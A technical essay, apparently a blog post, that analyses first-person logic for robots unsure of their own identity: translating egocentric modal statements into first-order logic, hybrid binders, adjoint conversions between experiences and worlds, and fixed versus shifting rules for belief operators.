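| `red` | my sensor sees red | `sees(X, red)` |
| `A φ` | φ is true of every robot | `∀Y φ(Y)` |
| `@₁ φ` | φ is true of robot 1 | `φ(robot 1)` |
| `M φ` | φ is true of every robot I monitor | `∀Y (monitors(X, Y) → φ(Y))` |
| `O φ` | φ is true of some other robot | `∃Y (Y ≠ X ∧ φ(Y))` |

The rules for "not" and "and" are unchanged. `M` is modelled on an operator for "all my friends", which *Epistemic Logic of Know-Who* (2020) traces to work by Jeremy Seligman, Fenrong Liu and Patrick Girard in 2013.

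The formula `O green` means "someone else sees green". With Y as its subject, `green` translates to `sees(Y, green)`, and the line for `O` then gives `∃Y (Y ≠ X ∧ sees(Y, green))`. X is still free, so whether the formula is true depends on which robot X is. If robot 3 is the only one that sees green, the formula is true for robots 1 and 2 and false for robot 3.

"My sensor sees red, but no robot I monitor sees red" is written `red ∧ M ¬red` and translates to `sees(X, red) ∧ ∀Y (monitors(X, Y) → ¬sees(Y, red))`. Epstein and colleagues give a sentence of the same form about an agent whose birthday is today but whose friends all have to work. Suppose that in w robot 1 monitors only robot 3, and robot 2 monitors only robot 1. The formula is true for robot 1, because it sees red and robot 3 does not. It is false for robot 2, which monitors a robot that sees red, and for robot 3, which does not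 see red.

Each line of the table gives an operator's truth condition in terms of X, so one can show, starting from the simplest parts, that any statement in the variable-free language is true at (w, a) exactly when its translation is true in w with X set to a. The variable-free language writes the four readings of `sees(X, red)` as `¬A¬red` for "some robot", `A red` for "every robot", `@₁ red` for "robot 1" and `red` for the free variable.

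### Limits of the plain language and the binder ↓

The translation turns every variable-free statement into a formula whose only free variable is X. Whether every such formula has a variable-free equivalent depends on which operators the language contains. A plain version of the language keeps `red`, "not", "and" and `M`, but lacks `A`, `O` and names. For languages of this type, the logician Johan van Benthem proved that a formula of ordinary first-order logic with one free variable is equivalent to the translation of a plain statement if and only if it is invariant under bisimulation.

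A bisimulation is a way of matching agents in one world with agents in another. Matched agents must have the same basic properties, and if either monitors an agent, the other must monitor a match for that agent. A formula is invariant under bisimulation if it always has the same truth value for any two matched agents.

For example, suppose one world contains a single robot, which sees red and monitors itself, and another contains two robots, which both see red and monitor each other. The lone robot can be matched with each of the pair. All three see red, and each monitors a robot that sees red, which monitors a robot that sees red, and so on. So every plain statement has the same truth value for all three. But "I monitor myself", or `monitors(X, X)`, is true only of the lone robot, and "Someone else sees red" is true only of the other two. By van Benthem's theorem, no plain statement is equivalent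 to either of these. Adding `A` would not help, because the matching covers every robot in both worlds.

The plain language cannot return to the agent it started from. After `M` has moved the evaluation to a robot that I monitor, no formula can test whether that robot is me. Hybrid logic, an extension of modal logic that goes back to Prior's work in the 1960s, makes this possible. One addition is the binder ↓x, which gives the name x to the agent the statement is currently about. From then on, the statement `x` is true only of that agent.

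"I monitor myself" is then `↓x ¬M¬x`, where `¬M¬` means "some robot that I monitor". For the lone robot, x names that robot, which monitors itself, so the statement is true. Each of the other two monitors a robot other than itself, so the statement is false for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy works through the opposite case, which in robot terms is `↓x M¬x`, or "no robot I monitor is me". Its translation is `∀Y (monitors(X, Y) → Y ≠ X)`, which is equivalent to `¬monitors(X, X)`. If the language also has `A`, it can define "someone else sees green" as `↓x ¬A¬(¬x ∧ green)`, so it no longer needs `O`.

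Some versions of the translation save on variables by alternating between two of them, and *Bounded Fragment and Hybrid Logic* points out that this goes wrong with ↓. For example, the correct translation of "some robot that I monitor monitors me" is `∃Y (monitors(X, Y) ∧ monitors(Y, X))`. A translation that reuses X for the second step produces `∃Y (monitors(X, Y) ∧ ∃X monitors(Y, X))`, which means only that some robot I monitor monitors somebody, because the inner ∃X captures the variable that stood for "me". Using a new variable each time, and never putting a quantifier on the X that means "I", avoids this error.

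Even with ↓, the language cannot express everything first-order logic can. *Hybrid logic is the bounded fragment of first order logic* (Areces, Blackburn and Marx, 1999) showed that ↓ together with @, the operator for "is true of", covers exactly the bounded fragment. In this fragment, quantifiers range only over agents related to one already under discussion, as in "every robot that I monitor". `A` removes this restriction. `∀Y φ` can be written as `↓x A ↓y @ₓ φ`, which names the current agent x, goes to each agent in turn and names it y, then returns to x and evaluates φ. So every first-order formula about the robots with X as its only free variable has an equivalent without X.

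### What the translation settles

The translation shows that ordinary logic can express "my sensor sees red" after all, using an open formula. The more complicated statements built from it also have first-order translations. Lopez was right that no closed formula would do and that "True" has to mean something slightly different, namely truth at a world-agent pair. But ordinary logic already included this way of evaluating formulas, because it is needed to explain the quantifiers.

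This does not make X more basic than the first person, because one can translate in either direction. Prior hoped to reduce talk about instants of time to tensed statements. He treated each variable for an instant as a proposition true only at that instant, and with a suitable binder he could translate the whole first-order theory of earlier and later. Philosophers still disagree about whether this got rid of instants, since the binder looks very much like a quantifier over them. The binder ↓x raises a similar doubt, because a first-person language can express everything X does only if it has something very like a variable of its own.

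*Worlds, times and selves revisited* (Tulenheimo 2015) explains that Prior's method can paraphrase away worlds and even persons as easily as instants. Prior noted that a strategy this general is of no direct use in metaphysics. Someone who is happy to do without instants may not be willing to do without people. For the same reason, the translation cannot show whether facts about "me" are really facts about the value of a variable, or the other way round.

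In practice, people choose between the languages for convenience. Epstein and colleagues find theirs simpler and more elegant because it needs no quantifiers or variables. Naumov and Ovchinnikova also avoid variables, but they grant that a language with agent variables might express things about names that theirs cannot.

Neither language explains how a robot comes to apply the formula to itself. Like Perry's other shoppers, all three robots could know every pair at which `sees(X, red)` is true without learning which pair was their own. Kaplan's rule gives X the right value, but it is for people who interpret the robot's formulas. The robot could store X and still treat it as standing for robot 2. Rast (2007), in *Reference and Indexicality*, analyses "I", "here" and "now" in a version of first-order logic that treats contexts as objects, but concedes that his theory cannot account for de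 se attitudes. He concludes that thoughts involving "I" are a matter of how people think, not what the words publicly mean.

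## Sets of experiences compared with world-agent pairs

Replacing Lopez's sets of experiences with sets of world-agent pairs does not change any robot's verdict. The reverse replacement often fails, because an experience does not record who has it or in which world. A robot that does not know its own number needs some of the statements lost this way.

### What readings alone can express

For any world v and any agent a in it, let s(v, a) be the experience that a has in v. Each robot in the running example has one sensor, so there are only two experiences, red and no red. In w, s(w, robot 1) and s(w, robot 2) are both red, and s(w, robot 3) is no red. A set of experiences B corresponds to the set of all pairs (v, a) for which s(v, a) is in B.

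A set P of world-agent pairs comes from some set of experiences exactly when, for any two pairs with the same readings, s(v, a) = s(u, b), P contains both (v, a) and (u, b) or neither. The condition is necessary because only the readings determine whether a pair belongs to P. To show that it is also sufficient, let B be the set of experiences that occur at pairs in P. Any pair whose experience is in B has the same readings as some pair in P, so it is also in P.

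Two experiences form only four sets, so Lopez's first-person language can express only four things about the robots: red, no red, one or the other, and neither. The 24 world-agent pairs form 2²⁴ sets, or nearly 17 million. Few of these are of interest, but the set for "I am robot 1" is. The agent variable expresses this sentence as `X = robot 1`, which is true at eight pairs. No set of experiences can express it. Such a set would have to contain red, because robot 1 sees red in w, but robot 2 also sees red in w and would therefore judge "I am robot 1" to be Here.

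More sensors would help only if they distinguished the robots, such as a camera that let each robot see the number on its own case. Models of distributed computing also rely on what an agent has registered. In *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action* (2016), for instance, an agent cannot distinguish two situations if its local state is the same in both. That rule compares one agent's states in different situations. In Lopez's model, different agents can also have the same experience, as robots 1 and 2 do.

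Restricting statements to sets of experiences lets a robot judge any statement Here or Absent by checking its sensors, whereas `X = robot 1` may be true without the robot having any way to find out. The restriction is sensible for reasoning about sensor signals, which is how Lopez wants to use first-person logic. But the robot that motivated her logic does not know which robot it is, and sets of experiences cannot express the possible answers. After reading red in w, robot 1 must be either robot 1 or robot 2. It has no statement for either possibility, so it cannot wonder which is true or divide its credence between them.

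Sets of experiences could express "I am robot 1" if each agent's experiences were counted separately, but those experiences would then be world-agent pairs. A commenter called cubefox pointed out that if two perfect doubles stub their toes at the same moment, each feels only its own pain, so there are two experiences that happen to be alike. If robots 1 and 2 likewise have separate experiences of red in w, a set can contain one without the other. But each experience would then include its owner, and also its world, since a reading in w is a different event from a reading in another world. The robot could also no longer tell from its sensors which experience it was having.

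### Readings that no agent has

Sets of experiences sometimes allow finer distinctions than sets of world-agent pairs. Lopez describes a robot with red, green and blue sensors. If each sensor is either on or off, there are eight possible experiences. Yellow light would trigger the red and green sensors together, and Lopez counts yellow as a possible experience even though the robot's universe contains no yellow tiles. "I see yellow" therefore corresponds to a set containing one experience, while a contradiction corresponds to the empty set. Both statements correspond to the empty set of world-agent pairs, because no agent sees yellow in any of the modelled worlds.

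The difference matters when the model is wrong. Lopez imagines adding a blue sensor to a robot whose world model does not allow for blue. The first time the sensor fires, the robot has a completely new experience and has to extend its model. A robot that reasons with experiences can judge "I see blue" to be Here and notice that none of its worlds fits, whereas a robot that reasons only with world-agent pairs has no possible pairs left, and its logic contains no record of what it saw. The designer can prevent this by including worlds with blue objects or faulty sensors, but must think of them in advance.

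*A many-sorted epistemic logic for chromatic hypergraphs* (Goubault, Kniazev and Ledent, 2023) separates formulas about worlds from formulas about agents' points of view, much as Lopez does. Every point of view must belong to at least one world, so the paper's models have no counterpart to the unexplained yellow.

### REALIZATION and SENSATIONS

Lopez's robot has to convert statements between its two logics. She calls the conversion from first-person to zeroth-person statements REALIZATION and the reverse SENSATIONS. She suspects the two are adjoint, which in category theory means that each is the other's best approximation to an inverse, but says she has not formalised the idea well enough to be confident.

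For sets, adjointness is a simple condition. Dzik, Järvinen and Kondo (2014), in *Characterizing intermediate tense logics in terms of Galois connections*, define a Galois connection between two ordered sets as a pair of maps f and g such that f(p) ≤ q if and only if p ≤ g(q). They note that a pair of adjoint functors is a Galois connection when the categories are ordered sets. Here the order is the subset relation, ⊆.

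Lopez gives no general definitions of her conversions, so the definitions here are a reconstruction. B is a set of experiences and A is a set of worlds.

- REALIZATION(B) is the set of worlds where some agent has an experience in B.
- SENSATIONS(A) is the set of experiences that occur only in worlds in A.

The two are adjoint if REALIZATION(B) ⊆ A exactly when B ⊆ SENSATIONS(A). The proof takes two lines:

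1. REALIZATION(B) ⊆ A means that for every pair (v, a), if s(v, a) is in B, then v is in A.
2. B ⊆ SENSATIONS(A) means that each experience in B occurs only in worlds in A, which is the same condition.

So Lopez's conjecture is true on these definitions, which also have a natural reading. REALIZATION turns "my sensor sees red" into "some robot sees red", which holds in seven of the eight worlds. An agent can infer that A is true from an experience that occurs only in worlds in A, so SENSATIONS turns A into "I can tell from my readings that A".

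Logicians already use adjunctions of this kind. One of the rules that Goubault and colleagues give for an agent a says that φ, a formula about a's point of view, entails "a knows that Ψ" exactly when "a has a point of view where φ holds" entails Ψ. *Epistemic actions as resources* defines knowledge as the right adjoint (the g in the definition above) of a map describing how things appear to the agent.

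However, Lopez describes using a world model to work out which experiences could occur. This suggests a different version of SENSATIONS, which would take A to the experiences that occur in at least one world in A. This version is not adjoint to "some agent has an experience in B". Red occurs in w, so {red} is a subset of SENSATIONS({w}), but REALIZATION({red}) contains seven worlds and is not a subset of {w}. The adjunction also fails with the two maps' roles reversed, because {w} is a subset of REALIZATION({red}), but SENSATIONS({w}) contains both experiences and is not a subset of {red}.

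Dzik and colleagues state the general pattern that if one operator has an "exists" condition, its adjoint has a "for all" condition. There are therefore two ways to pair the conversions.

| REALIZATION takes B to the worlds where | SENSATIONS takes A to the experiences that occur |
|---|---|
| some agent has an experience in B | only in worlds in A |
| every agent has an experience in B | in at least one world in A |

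Both versions of REALIZATION put a quantifier in front of "sees red", which gives the readings that Lopez rejected in her reply about X. These readings are acceptable for describing the world to others, but not for expressing what robot 1 believes about itself.

In the logic of Goubault and colleagues, each formula about a point of view concerns a named agent, who has at most one point of view in a world. "Some" and "every" therefore differ only if the agent is absent, as when a process in a computer network has crashed. Lopez leaves out the names, so a single world can contain several experiences, and the difference between "some" and "every" matters much more.

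Another commenter asked about robots with a synchronised sensor that triggers for all of them whenever any of them observes red. "My synchronised sensor is on" would be true of all the robots in a world or none of them, so "some" and "every" agree again. The statement is therefore zeroth-person, even though its meaning is a set of experiences. This shows that a statement can be about a robot's own sensors without its truth varying between robots.

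### What a round trip loses

Because the two conversions form a Galois connection, B is always a subset of SENSATIONS(REALIZATION(B)), and REALIZATION(SENSATIONS(A)) is always a subset of A. Neither inclusion has to be an equality, so the conversions need not undo each other.

Under the first pair of definitions in the table, let A be the four worlds where robot 1 sees red. SENSATIONS(A) is empty, because both red and no red also occur in worlds outside A, where other robots have those readings. Converting back gives the empty set of worlds, so "robot 1 sees red" becomes a contradiction. Of the 256 sets of worlds in the model, only four are unchanged by converting to experiences and back: "some robot sees red", "some robot does not see red", the set of all worlds and the empty set.

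Round trips that start from experiences can do better. In the full model, {red} becomes the seven worlds where some robot sees red, and then {red} again. But if the robot already knows which world it is in, w is the only world left in its model, and REALIZATION({red}) is {w}. Both experiences occur only in w, so converting back gives {red, no red}, which excludes nothing. With pairs, the same reading leaves (w, robot 1) and (w, robot 2) and excludes (w, robot 3). The round trip loses this information about which robot it is.

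Lopez expected the conversions to lose something. She told one commenter that they exist but are not an isomorphism (a perfect two-way match), and she described turning evidence into a statement about the world as imperfect. She also noticed that a different robot could reason from the converted statement to the same conclusion, but that for this robot the conclusion would be about "them".

### Statements that mix readings and facts about the world

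Cubefox mainly objected that many statements are about both the speaker and the outside world, so their meaning cannot be either a set of experiences or a set of worlds. The discussion used the example "I will see red", which also involves time. "I see red and exactly two robots do" raises the same problem without involving time.

No set of worlds expresses this statement, because in w it is true of robots 1 and 2 and false of robot 3. A set of experiences would have to contain red, but then the statement would also be Here for the robots in the world where all three see red. A set of world-agent pairs can express it. If T is an ordinary sentence meaning "exactly two robots see red", the formula is `sees(X, red) ∧ T`. The first part is true at 12 pairs, and T is true at all nine pairs in the three worlds with exactly two red readings. Both are true at six pairs.

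"I see red and exactly two robots do" is hard to express in a logic with two separate kinds of formula. In the grammar of Goubault and colleagues, "and" can join two formulas about one agent's point of view, or two about the world, but not one of each. An operator can turn the formula about the world into one about the agent's point of view, as in "I see red and I know that exactly two robots do", but that is a stronger statement.

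Lopez's robot might do without the combined statement by judging "I see red" to be Here and "exactly two robots see red" to be True. This works if the robot is certain of both parts, but not for "if I see red, then exactly two robots do". Suppose a robot knows nothing else and learns this before looking at its sensor. Its alternatives are now 18 pairs: the 12 whose agents see no red, and the six from the last example. If it must record worlds and experiences separately, it can rule out the world where all three see red, but no other world and neither experience. When it then looks and sees red, it should conclude that exactly two robots do, but its separate records still allow the three worlds where only one robot does.

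Cubefox proposed replacing both kinds of meaning with a single one, which depends on how strongly each possible experience would confirm a statement. Two statements would then have the same meaning if every experience confirms them to the same degree. Another commenter asked where the degrees come from, since one normally needs to know what a statement means before working out how likely it is. Cubefox answered that they are the agent's subjective probabilities. The theory does not cover how the agent computes them.

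The robot example raises another difficulty. If a robot has no reason to favour any number, and red and no red are the only possible experiences, each experience confirms "I am robot 1" and "I am robot 2" equally. The two statements would then have the same meaning, although they cannot both be true. This problem would not arise if the robot could see its own number, but it would not arise in Lopez's original theory either.

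Lopez acknowledged that a more complex semantics that combines worlds and experiences might be needed. The simplest version pairs each world with each experience that somebody has in it. The robot model has 14 such pairs, because the two worlds where all the readings agree have one each and the other six have two each. Sets of these pairs can express both "I see red and exactly two robots do" and the conditional. Mixed statements therefore show that worlds and experiences must be combined, but they do not yet show that the model has to specify which agent is which.

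Whether it does depends on whether two agents in the same world can have the same reading. Goubault and colleagues use a card game in which three players, a, b and c, each receive one of four cards, and the fourth stays hidden. The 24 possible deals give 72 world-agent pairs. No two players hold the same card, so each pair has a different combination of deal and card. A player who forgot which player they were could still express "I am player a" as "I hold the card that a received". The robots can say only "my reading is the same as robot 1's", which in w is also true of robot 2.

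## How a belief operator changes the value of X

The formula `sees(X, red)` is about a robot's sensor. Adding a belief operator in front gives `B sees(X, red)`, or "I believe that my sensor sees red", which is about what the robot believes. B has no subscript because the believer is X. As before, the belief holds if the embedded statement is true in all the believer's alternatives. The model therefore needs a rule for which robot X stands for in each alternative, and logicians have used two such rules.

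- Fixed rule: `B φ` is true at (w, a) if φ is true at (v, a) for every world v that agent a, in w, cannot rule out.
- Shifting rule: `B φ` is true at (w, a) if φ is true at (v, b) for every pair (v, b) such that a, in w, cannot rule out being b in v.

X keeps its value in every alternative under the fixed rule, where the alternatives are worlds. The shifting rule instead uses world-agent pairs as alternatives, and each pair gives X its own value. The fixed rule is the special case of the shifting rule in which every pair gives X the value it already had.

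Suppose robot 1 knows that the world is w, where robots 1 and 2 see red and robot 3 does not. It then reads red on its sensor. Under the fixed rule, its only alternative is w, where X is still robot 1. Under the shifting rule, it has two alternatives, (w, robot 1) and (w, robot 2).

| Does robot 1 believe this? | X fixed | X shifts, before it looks | X shifts, after it reads red |
|---|---|---|---|
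| `sees(robot 1, red)` | yes | yes | yes |
| `sees(X, red)` | yes | no | yes |
| `X ≠ robot 3` | yes | no | yes |
| `X = robot 1` | yes | no | no |

The fixed rule needs only one column because looking makes no difference. Once robot 1 knows that the world is w, it automatically knows that it is robot 1 and that its own sensor sees red. Under this rule, as long as "robot 1" refers to the same machine in every world, robot 1 believes something about itself exactly when it believes the same thing about robot 1. Lopez's robot, which knows everything about w except which robot it is, cannot exist in this model.

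Logicians who use the fixed rule can still describe agents that do not know who they are, by letting names refer to different agents in different worlds.

### Agents who do not know their own names

*When Names Are Not Commonly Known* (Wang and Seligman, 2018) opens with an example in which Charles watches Bob kill Adam. Charles could identify both men to the police, but he does not know their names. Dave learns the names from the local news but could not pick either man out of a line-up. In one sense both Charles and Dave know that Bob killed Adam. Standard epistemic logic has trouble distinguishing Charles's knowledge from Dave's because it assumes that everyone knows who bears which name.

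The logic has names, variables and an operator `[x := t]`, which sets the variable x to the agent that t currently refers to. The term t can be a name or a variable. A name can refer to different agents in different worlds, while an assignment σ gives each variable its value regardless of the world.

| Formula | True in world w under assignment σ if |
|---|---|
| `t = u` | t and u refer to the same agent in w |
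| `P(t)` | the agent that t refers to in w has property P in w (and similarly for relations) |
| `¬φ` | φ is not true in w under σ |
| `φ ∧ ψ` | φ and ψ are both true in w under σ |
| `K_t φ` | φ is true under σ in every world that the agent t refers to in w cannot distinguish from w |
| `[x := t] φ` | φ is true in w under the assignment that gives x the agent t refers to in w and otherwise agrees with σ |

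The line for `K_t` is the fixed rule, which changes the world but leaves σ unchanged, so every variable keeps its value. The formula `[x := Bob] K_Charles killer(x)` means that Charles knows of the man Bob that he is a killer, while `K_Dave killer(Bob)` means that Dave knows that whoever is named Bob is a killer.

An agent can fail to know its own name in this logic. Suppose machine a is named "robot 1" in the actual world but cannot rule out a world in which machine b has that name. Then `[x := robot 1] ¬K_x (x = robot 1)` is true. But when x and y have the same value, every agent knows that x is y, because `x = y → K_t (x = y)` is true in every model. Machine a is therefore unsure only of its name. Naumov and Ovchinnikova allow the same kind of ignorance in their models, using the example of an adopted child who may not know the name she was given at birth.

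This kind of ignorance undermines a familiar principle of epistemic logic, that whoever knows something knows that they know it. Machine a might be robot 1 and know that the power is low, but consider it possible that machine b is robot 1 and does not know this. Then robot 1 knows that the power is low, but does not know that robot 1 knows it. The principle still holds if a variable refers to the knower, since a knows that a knows.

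Wang and Seligman also apply the logic to an example of Grove's, in which a broken robot, named a, wants to be sure that the maintenance robot, named b, knows it needs help. If b knows only that "the robot named a" needs help and cannot tell which robot that is, a has no reason to expect help. They distinguish four readings of what a might know, because the description can pick out each robot either by name or as a particular individual. When it picks out both as particular individuals, the formula is `[x := a][y := b] K_a K_y needs_help(x)`. Since x is the broken robot in every world, none of the four readings lets a know that x needs help while wondering whether it is x. The logic can therefore distinguish knowledge about a name from knowledge about its bearer, but not de re knowledge about oneself from de se knowledge.

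More recent logics make a similar distinction between names and variables. In *Decidability in First-Order Modal Logic with Non-Rigid Constants and Definite Descriptions* (2025), names and descriptions can change their reference from world to world, while the assignment determines what variables refer to. *Impure Simplicial Complex and Term-Modal Logic with Assignment Operators* (2025) allows names only inside the assignment operator and lets variables refer only to living agents.

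### The egocentric clauses and Grove and Halpern's models

Egocentric logics have no variables to hold fixed, but they can still follow the fixed rule by holding fixed the agent that a statement is about. Epstein and colleagues use three knowledge operators. In the table, a's alternatives in w are the worlds that contain a and that a cannot distinguish from w.

| Formula | Meaning | True of agent a in world w if |
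|---|---|---|
| `K φ` | I know φ about myself | φ is true of a in all of a's alternatives |
| `R φ` | I know de re who is φ | there is one agent who is present in all of a's alternatives and of whom φ is true in each |
| `D φ` | I know de dicto who is φ | there is a name such that, in each of a's alternatives, φ is true of everyone to whom a would apply it there |

In the Mafia example, player b is the next victim but cannot rule out a state of the game in which player a is the victim. "Is victim" is true of b in one state and false of b in the other, so b does not know that it is the victim. This is ordinary uncertainty about the world, because the clause for `K` keeps b as the agent in both states and depends only on what is true of b in each.

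Even the principle that knowledge is true depends on whose knowledge it is. `K φ → φ` is valid here because both halves are about the same agent. But *Agent-Knowledge Logic for Alternative Epistemic Logic* (2024) points out that `@ₙ K p → p` can fail in Facebook logic, an egocentric logic of friendship and knowledge. For example, robot 1 may know that its own sensor detects red when mine does not.

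The models behind these clauses go back to Grove and Halpern's *Naming and Identity in a Multi-Agent Epistemic Logic* (1991). In Epstein and colleagues' version, each agent has its own relation, which connects worlds that the agent cannot distinguish. A separate "identification mechanism" lists which names each agent can use for which agents in each world. A name can depend on who uses it, like "my mother", or fit several people, like "locksmith". An agent's relation connects only worlds, so it never connects being a in one world to being b in another. Agents in these models can therefore be ignorant of their identity only in the way machine a was, by not knowing which names apply to them.

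Grove and Halpern changed their treatment of names but, as far as the later accounts show, not their view of how a belief operator changes the value of X. According to *Epistemic Logic of Know-Who*, their 1993 version required the bearer of a name to be present in the world and no longer let names depend on who uses them, which excludes "my mother". In *Naming and identity in epistemic logic part II* (1995), Grove examined the difference between agents and the names they use when reasoning about each other, and argued that the simplest theories of naming are often inadequate for applications in computer science. He let names depend on their users again and gave each name exactly one bearer for each user in each world.

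If names can depend on who uses them, we can add the name "self", which every agent applies to itself. In one of their proofs, Epstein and colleagues use models in which "self" is the only name, which makes `D` equivalent to `K`. But "self" does not help Lopez's robot. When robot 1 uses "self", the name refers to robot 1 in all of its alternatives, so robot 1 still cannot wonder whether it is robot 2.

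### Alternatives that include the agent

In *Indexical Knowledge in Robot Plans* (1990), Lespérance and Levesque wanted a logic for robots that can act without knowing objectively who they are. They drew on Perry and especially Lewis. Each formula in their logic is true or false at a triple (w, a, t) of a world, an agent and a time, given an assignment of values to the ordinary variables. The term `self` refers to a, and `now` refers to t.

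| Formula | True at (w, a, t) if |
|---|---|
| `By(r, φ)` | φ is true at (w, b, t), where b is the agent that r refers to |
| `At(s, φ)` | φ is true at (w, a, u), where u is the time that s refers to |
| `Know(φ)` | φ is true at every triple (w′, a′, t′) that K relates to (w, a, t) |

K relates (w, a, t) to (w′, a′, t′) if what agent a knows in w at time t is consistent with the world being w′, the agent being a′ and the time being t′. The clause for `Know` is the shifting rule with times added. Ignoring time, after robot 1 has read red, K relates (w, robot 1) to itself and to (w, robot 2). At (w, robot 1), `Know(sees(self, red))` is therefore true and `Know(self = robot 1)` is false.

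Lespérance and Levesque require K to be reflexive, so that knowledge is true, and transitive, so that agents know what they know. Suppose that only robot 1 has looked at its sensor. Robot 2 knows that the world is w, but for all it knows it is robot 3. If robot 1 could not rule out being robot 2, transitivity would imply that it could not rule out being robot 3 either, and it would have learned nothing from its reading. Robot 1 must therefore be able to rule out being robot 2. This makes sense if the description of w includes who has looked, because robot 1 knows that it has. In the example with two alternatives, robots 1 and 2 must therefore be alike in whether they have looked, as well as in their readings.

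The assignment does not change when K leads from one triple to another, so an ordinary variable keeps its value even in this logic. Only `self` and `now`, and expressions that depend on them, shift. That makes it possible to state the distinction that the fixed rule lost. Before robot 1 has looked, it knows that robot 1 sees red but not that its own sensor does:

- `∃y (y = self ∧ Know(sees(y, red)))` is true. There is a robot, in fact robot 1 itself, that robot 1 knows to see red.
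- `Know(sees(self, red))` is false, because (w, robot 3) is still an alternative.

The formulas express de re and de se knowledge respectively. Under the fixed rule they would always have the same truth value.

Even the shifting rule does not capture Perry's failure to recognize himself in the mirror. Perry knew that he was John Perry, so X is John Perry in all his alternatives. If an ordinary variable stands for the man in the mirror, who is also John Perry, then believing that this man is making a mess amounts to believing "I am making a mess". Modeling Perry's mistake requires a description, "the man in the mirror", that refers to somebody else in some of his alternatives, as Wang and Seligman's names can.

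The commenter's X has to behave like `self`, which is not how logicians treat ordinary variables, but the shifting rule can still be expressed in ordinary first-order logic. Wang and Seligman translate their operator into first-order logic by quantifying over worlds, and the same method works for the shifting rule if one also quantifies over agents. `Alt` stands for "is an alternative", and φ(v, Y) means that φ is true of Y in world v.

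| Rule | Translation of `B φ(X)` in world w |
|---|---|
| Fixed | `∀v (Alt(w, X, v) → φ(v, X))` |
| Shifting | `∀v ∀Y (Alt(w, X, v, Y) → φ(v, Y))` |

Under the fixed rule, X stays free inside the belief. Under the shifting rule, a variable Y bound by ∀Y replaces X inside the belief, and X remains only as the believer. The robots can still disagree on the statement, although Lopez warned that a quantifier would make them all agree. `B sees(X, red)` can be true for robot 1 and false for robot 3 because the pairs that count as alternatives depend on X.

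Once the believer is named, all the robots agree on the statement's truth value. For example, "Robot 1 knows that its own sensor sees red" is written `By(robot 1, Know(sees(self, red)))`, a zeroth-person statement that reports a first-person belief. The English word "I" refers to the speaker even inside a belief report, so if robot 2 says "robot 1 knows that I see red", the "I" is robot 2. In that position, `self` behaves more like a bound "he". Lespérance and Levesque acknowledge that `self` and `now` are not meant to match particular English words.

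Researchers still use this approach or look for alternatives. *Digitalizing Uncertain Information* (2025) builds Lewis's possible individuals into the design of an information system, with a special sign that refers to the system itself at the present moment. *Guises and Perspectives* (2026) sketches a logic that puts the first-person element in the embedded statement and writes de se knowledge as `K_g(Self(g, φ))`.

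### Swapping the robots instead

A modeller can keep the fixed rule and still get the shifting rule's results by adding worlds in which the robots have swapped places, as Stalnaker does for the two gods. As before, let a, b and c be the machines and 1, 2 and 3 the numbers painted on them. World w then becomes six worlds, one for each way of assigning the numbers to the machines, and "Robot 1" now means "the machine with the number 1". Suppose machine a has number 1 and has read red. It cannot rule out the four worlds in which its number is 1 or 2.

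| a | b | c | `sees(X, red)`, with X = a | `X = robot 1`, with X = a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | true | true |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | true | true |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | true | false |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | true | false |

X is machine a throughout, as the fixed rule requires, and yet the verdicts are those that the shifting rule gave.

This works for every statement in the variable-free language of the earlier translation, with B added. Let p be an arrangement of the numbers, so that p(m) is the robot whose number machine m bears. Each new world is an old world v together with an arrangement p. Let machine m in (v, p) be unable to rule out (u, q) exactly when robot p(m) in v could not rule out being robot q(m) in u. A statement is then true of machine m in (v, p) if and only if it was true of robot p(m) in v:

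1. For statements about sensors, this holds by the way the new worlds are set up.
2. "Not", "and", "every robot", "robot 1" and "every robot I monitor" preserve it, because each arrangement matches the machines one-to-one with the robots.
3. For B, machine m believes φ if φ is true of m in every (u, q) that it cannot rule out. If the claim already holds for φ, this means that φ was true of robot q(m) in u in each case. These robots, with their worlds, are exactly the old alternatives, because m bears every number in some arrangement.

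The proof needs only three of the six arrangements, provided that each robot bears each number once across the three, as in 1-2-3, 2-3-1 and 3-1-2. The eight original worlds then become 24 instead of 48, which matches the number of world-agent pairs the shifting rule started with. For n robots, the modeller needs only n of the n! arrangements, so the number of worlds grows only by a factor of n.

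A more serious drawback is that the model must specify which machine is which across worlds, even when only the painted numbers differ. In *An Epistemic Perspective on Agent Awareness*, Naumov and Pavlova (2025) use the fixed rule for "knows φ about herself" and take such identities as given, while noting that philosophers dispute whether they exist. In their example, Ann sees an unmarked police car and cannot rule out that it is the self-driving taxi she has booked. They draw arrows between the two worlds to show that it is the same car in both. The shifting rule also needs such identities for its names and ordinary variables, but not for `self`, because K directly specifies who the agent might be.

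The swapped worlds also change what variables for other robots mean. Under the shifting rule, before robot 1 looks, it knows of the individual robot 2 that it sees red. In the swapped model, machine a does not know this of machine b, because b might have the number 3. It knows only that whichever machine has the number 2 sees red. A formula that carries a variable into a belief can therefore change its truth value, unless the modeller reinterprets the variable to range over painted numbers instead of machines. The proof covered only statements without such variables.

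Philosophers still debate whether de se belief can be a kind of de re belief, as the fixed rule makes it. Caie and Ninan (2025), in *First-Person Propositions*, defend the view that beliefs are relations to propositions whose truth does not vary between individuals. They develop an account on which ascribing a property to oneself is believing, of the person one is, that this person has the property. On balance, though, they prefer to identify self-ascription with belief in a particular de dicto proposition. Their main reason for treating beliefs as relations to propositions is that a speaker can tell a listener what she believes about herself, and the listener can come to agree.

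## Beliefs about other agents' beliefs, and what agents can tell each other

Since "I" refers to the speaker even inside a belief report, people need another expression, such as "he himself", to report somebody else's first-person belief. In an example from *The Irreducibility of the Indexical 'I'*, Privatus says that the editor of the magazine *Soul* knows that he himself is a millionaire. The editor would express this by saying "I am a millionaire". "The editor knows that the editor is a millionaire" reports different knowledge, and may be false if he has not yet heard of his appointment.

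In a series of papers in the 1960s, the philosopher Hector-Neri Castañeda wrote "he*" for this use of "he himself" and called it a quasi-indicator. It attributes an "I" thought to the person the sentence is about, not to the speaker. Rapaport, Shapiro and Wiebe (1997), in *Quasi-Indexicals and Knowledge Reports*, blame a "poverty of English" for "he*" looking the same as an ordinary "he". Tuburi and Mandarin have separate pronouns for the quasi-indicator.

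### One variable for each believer

In the sentence "robot 1 believes that robot 2 believes that it itself sees red", "it itself" could refer to either robot. Under the shifting rule, a belief operator gives X a new value in each of the believer's alternatives. The first operator sets X to whichever robot the first believer might be, and the second overwrites that value, so "it itself" can only refer to robot 2. Grove's special name "I" also refers only to the nearest knower. Rapaport and colleagues quote his reading of one formula as "n knows that m knows that he himself knows".

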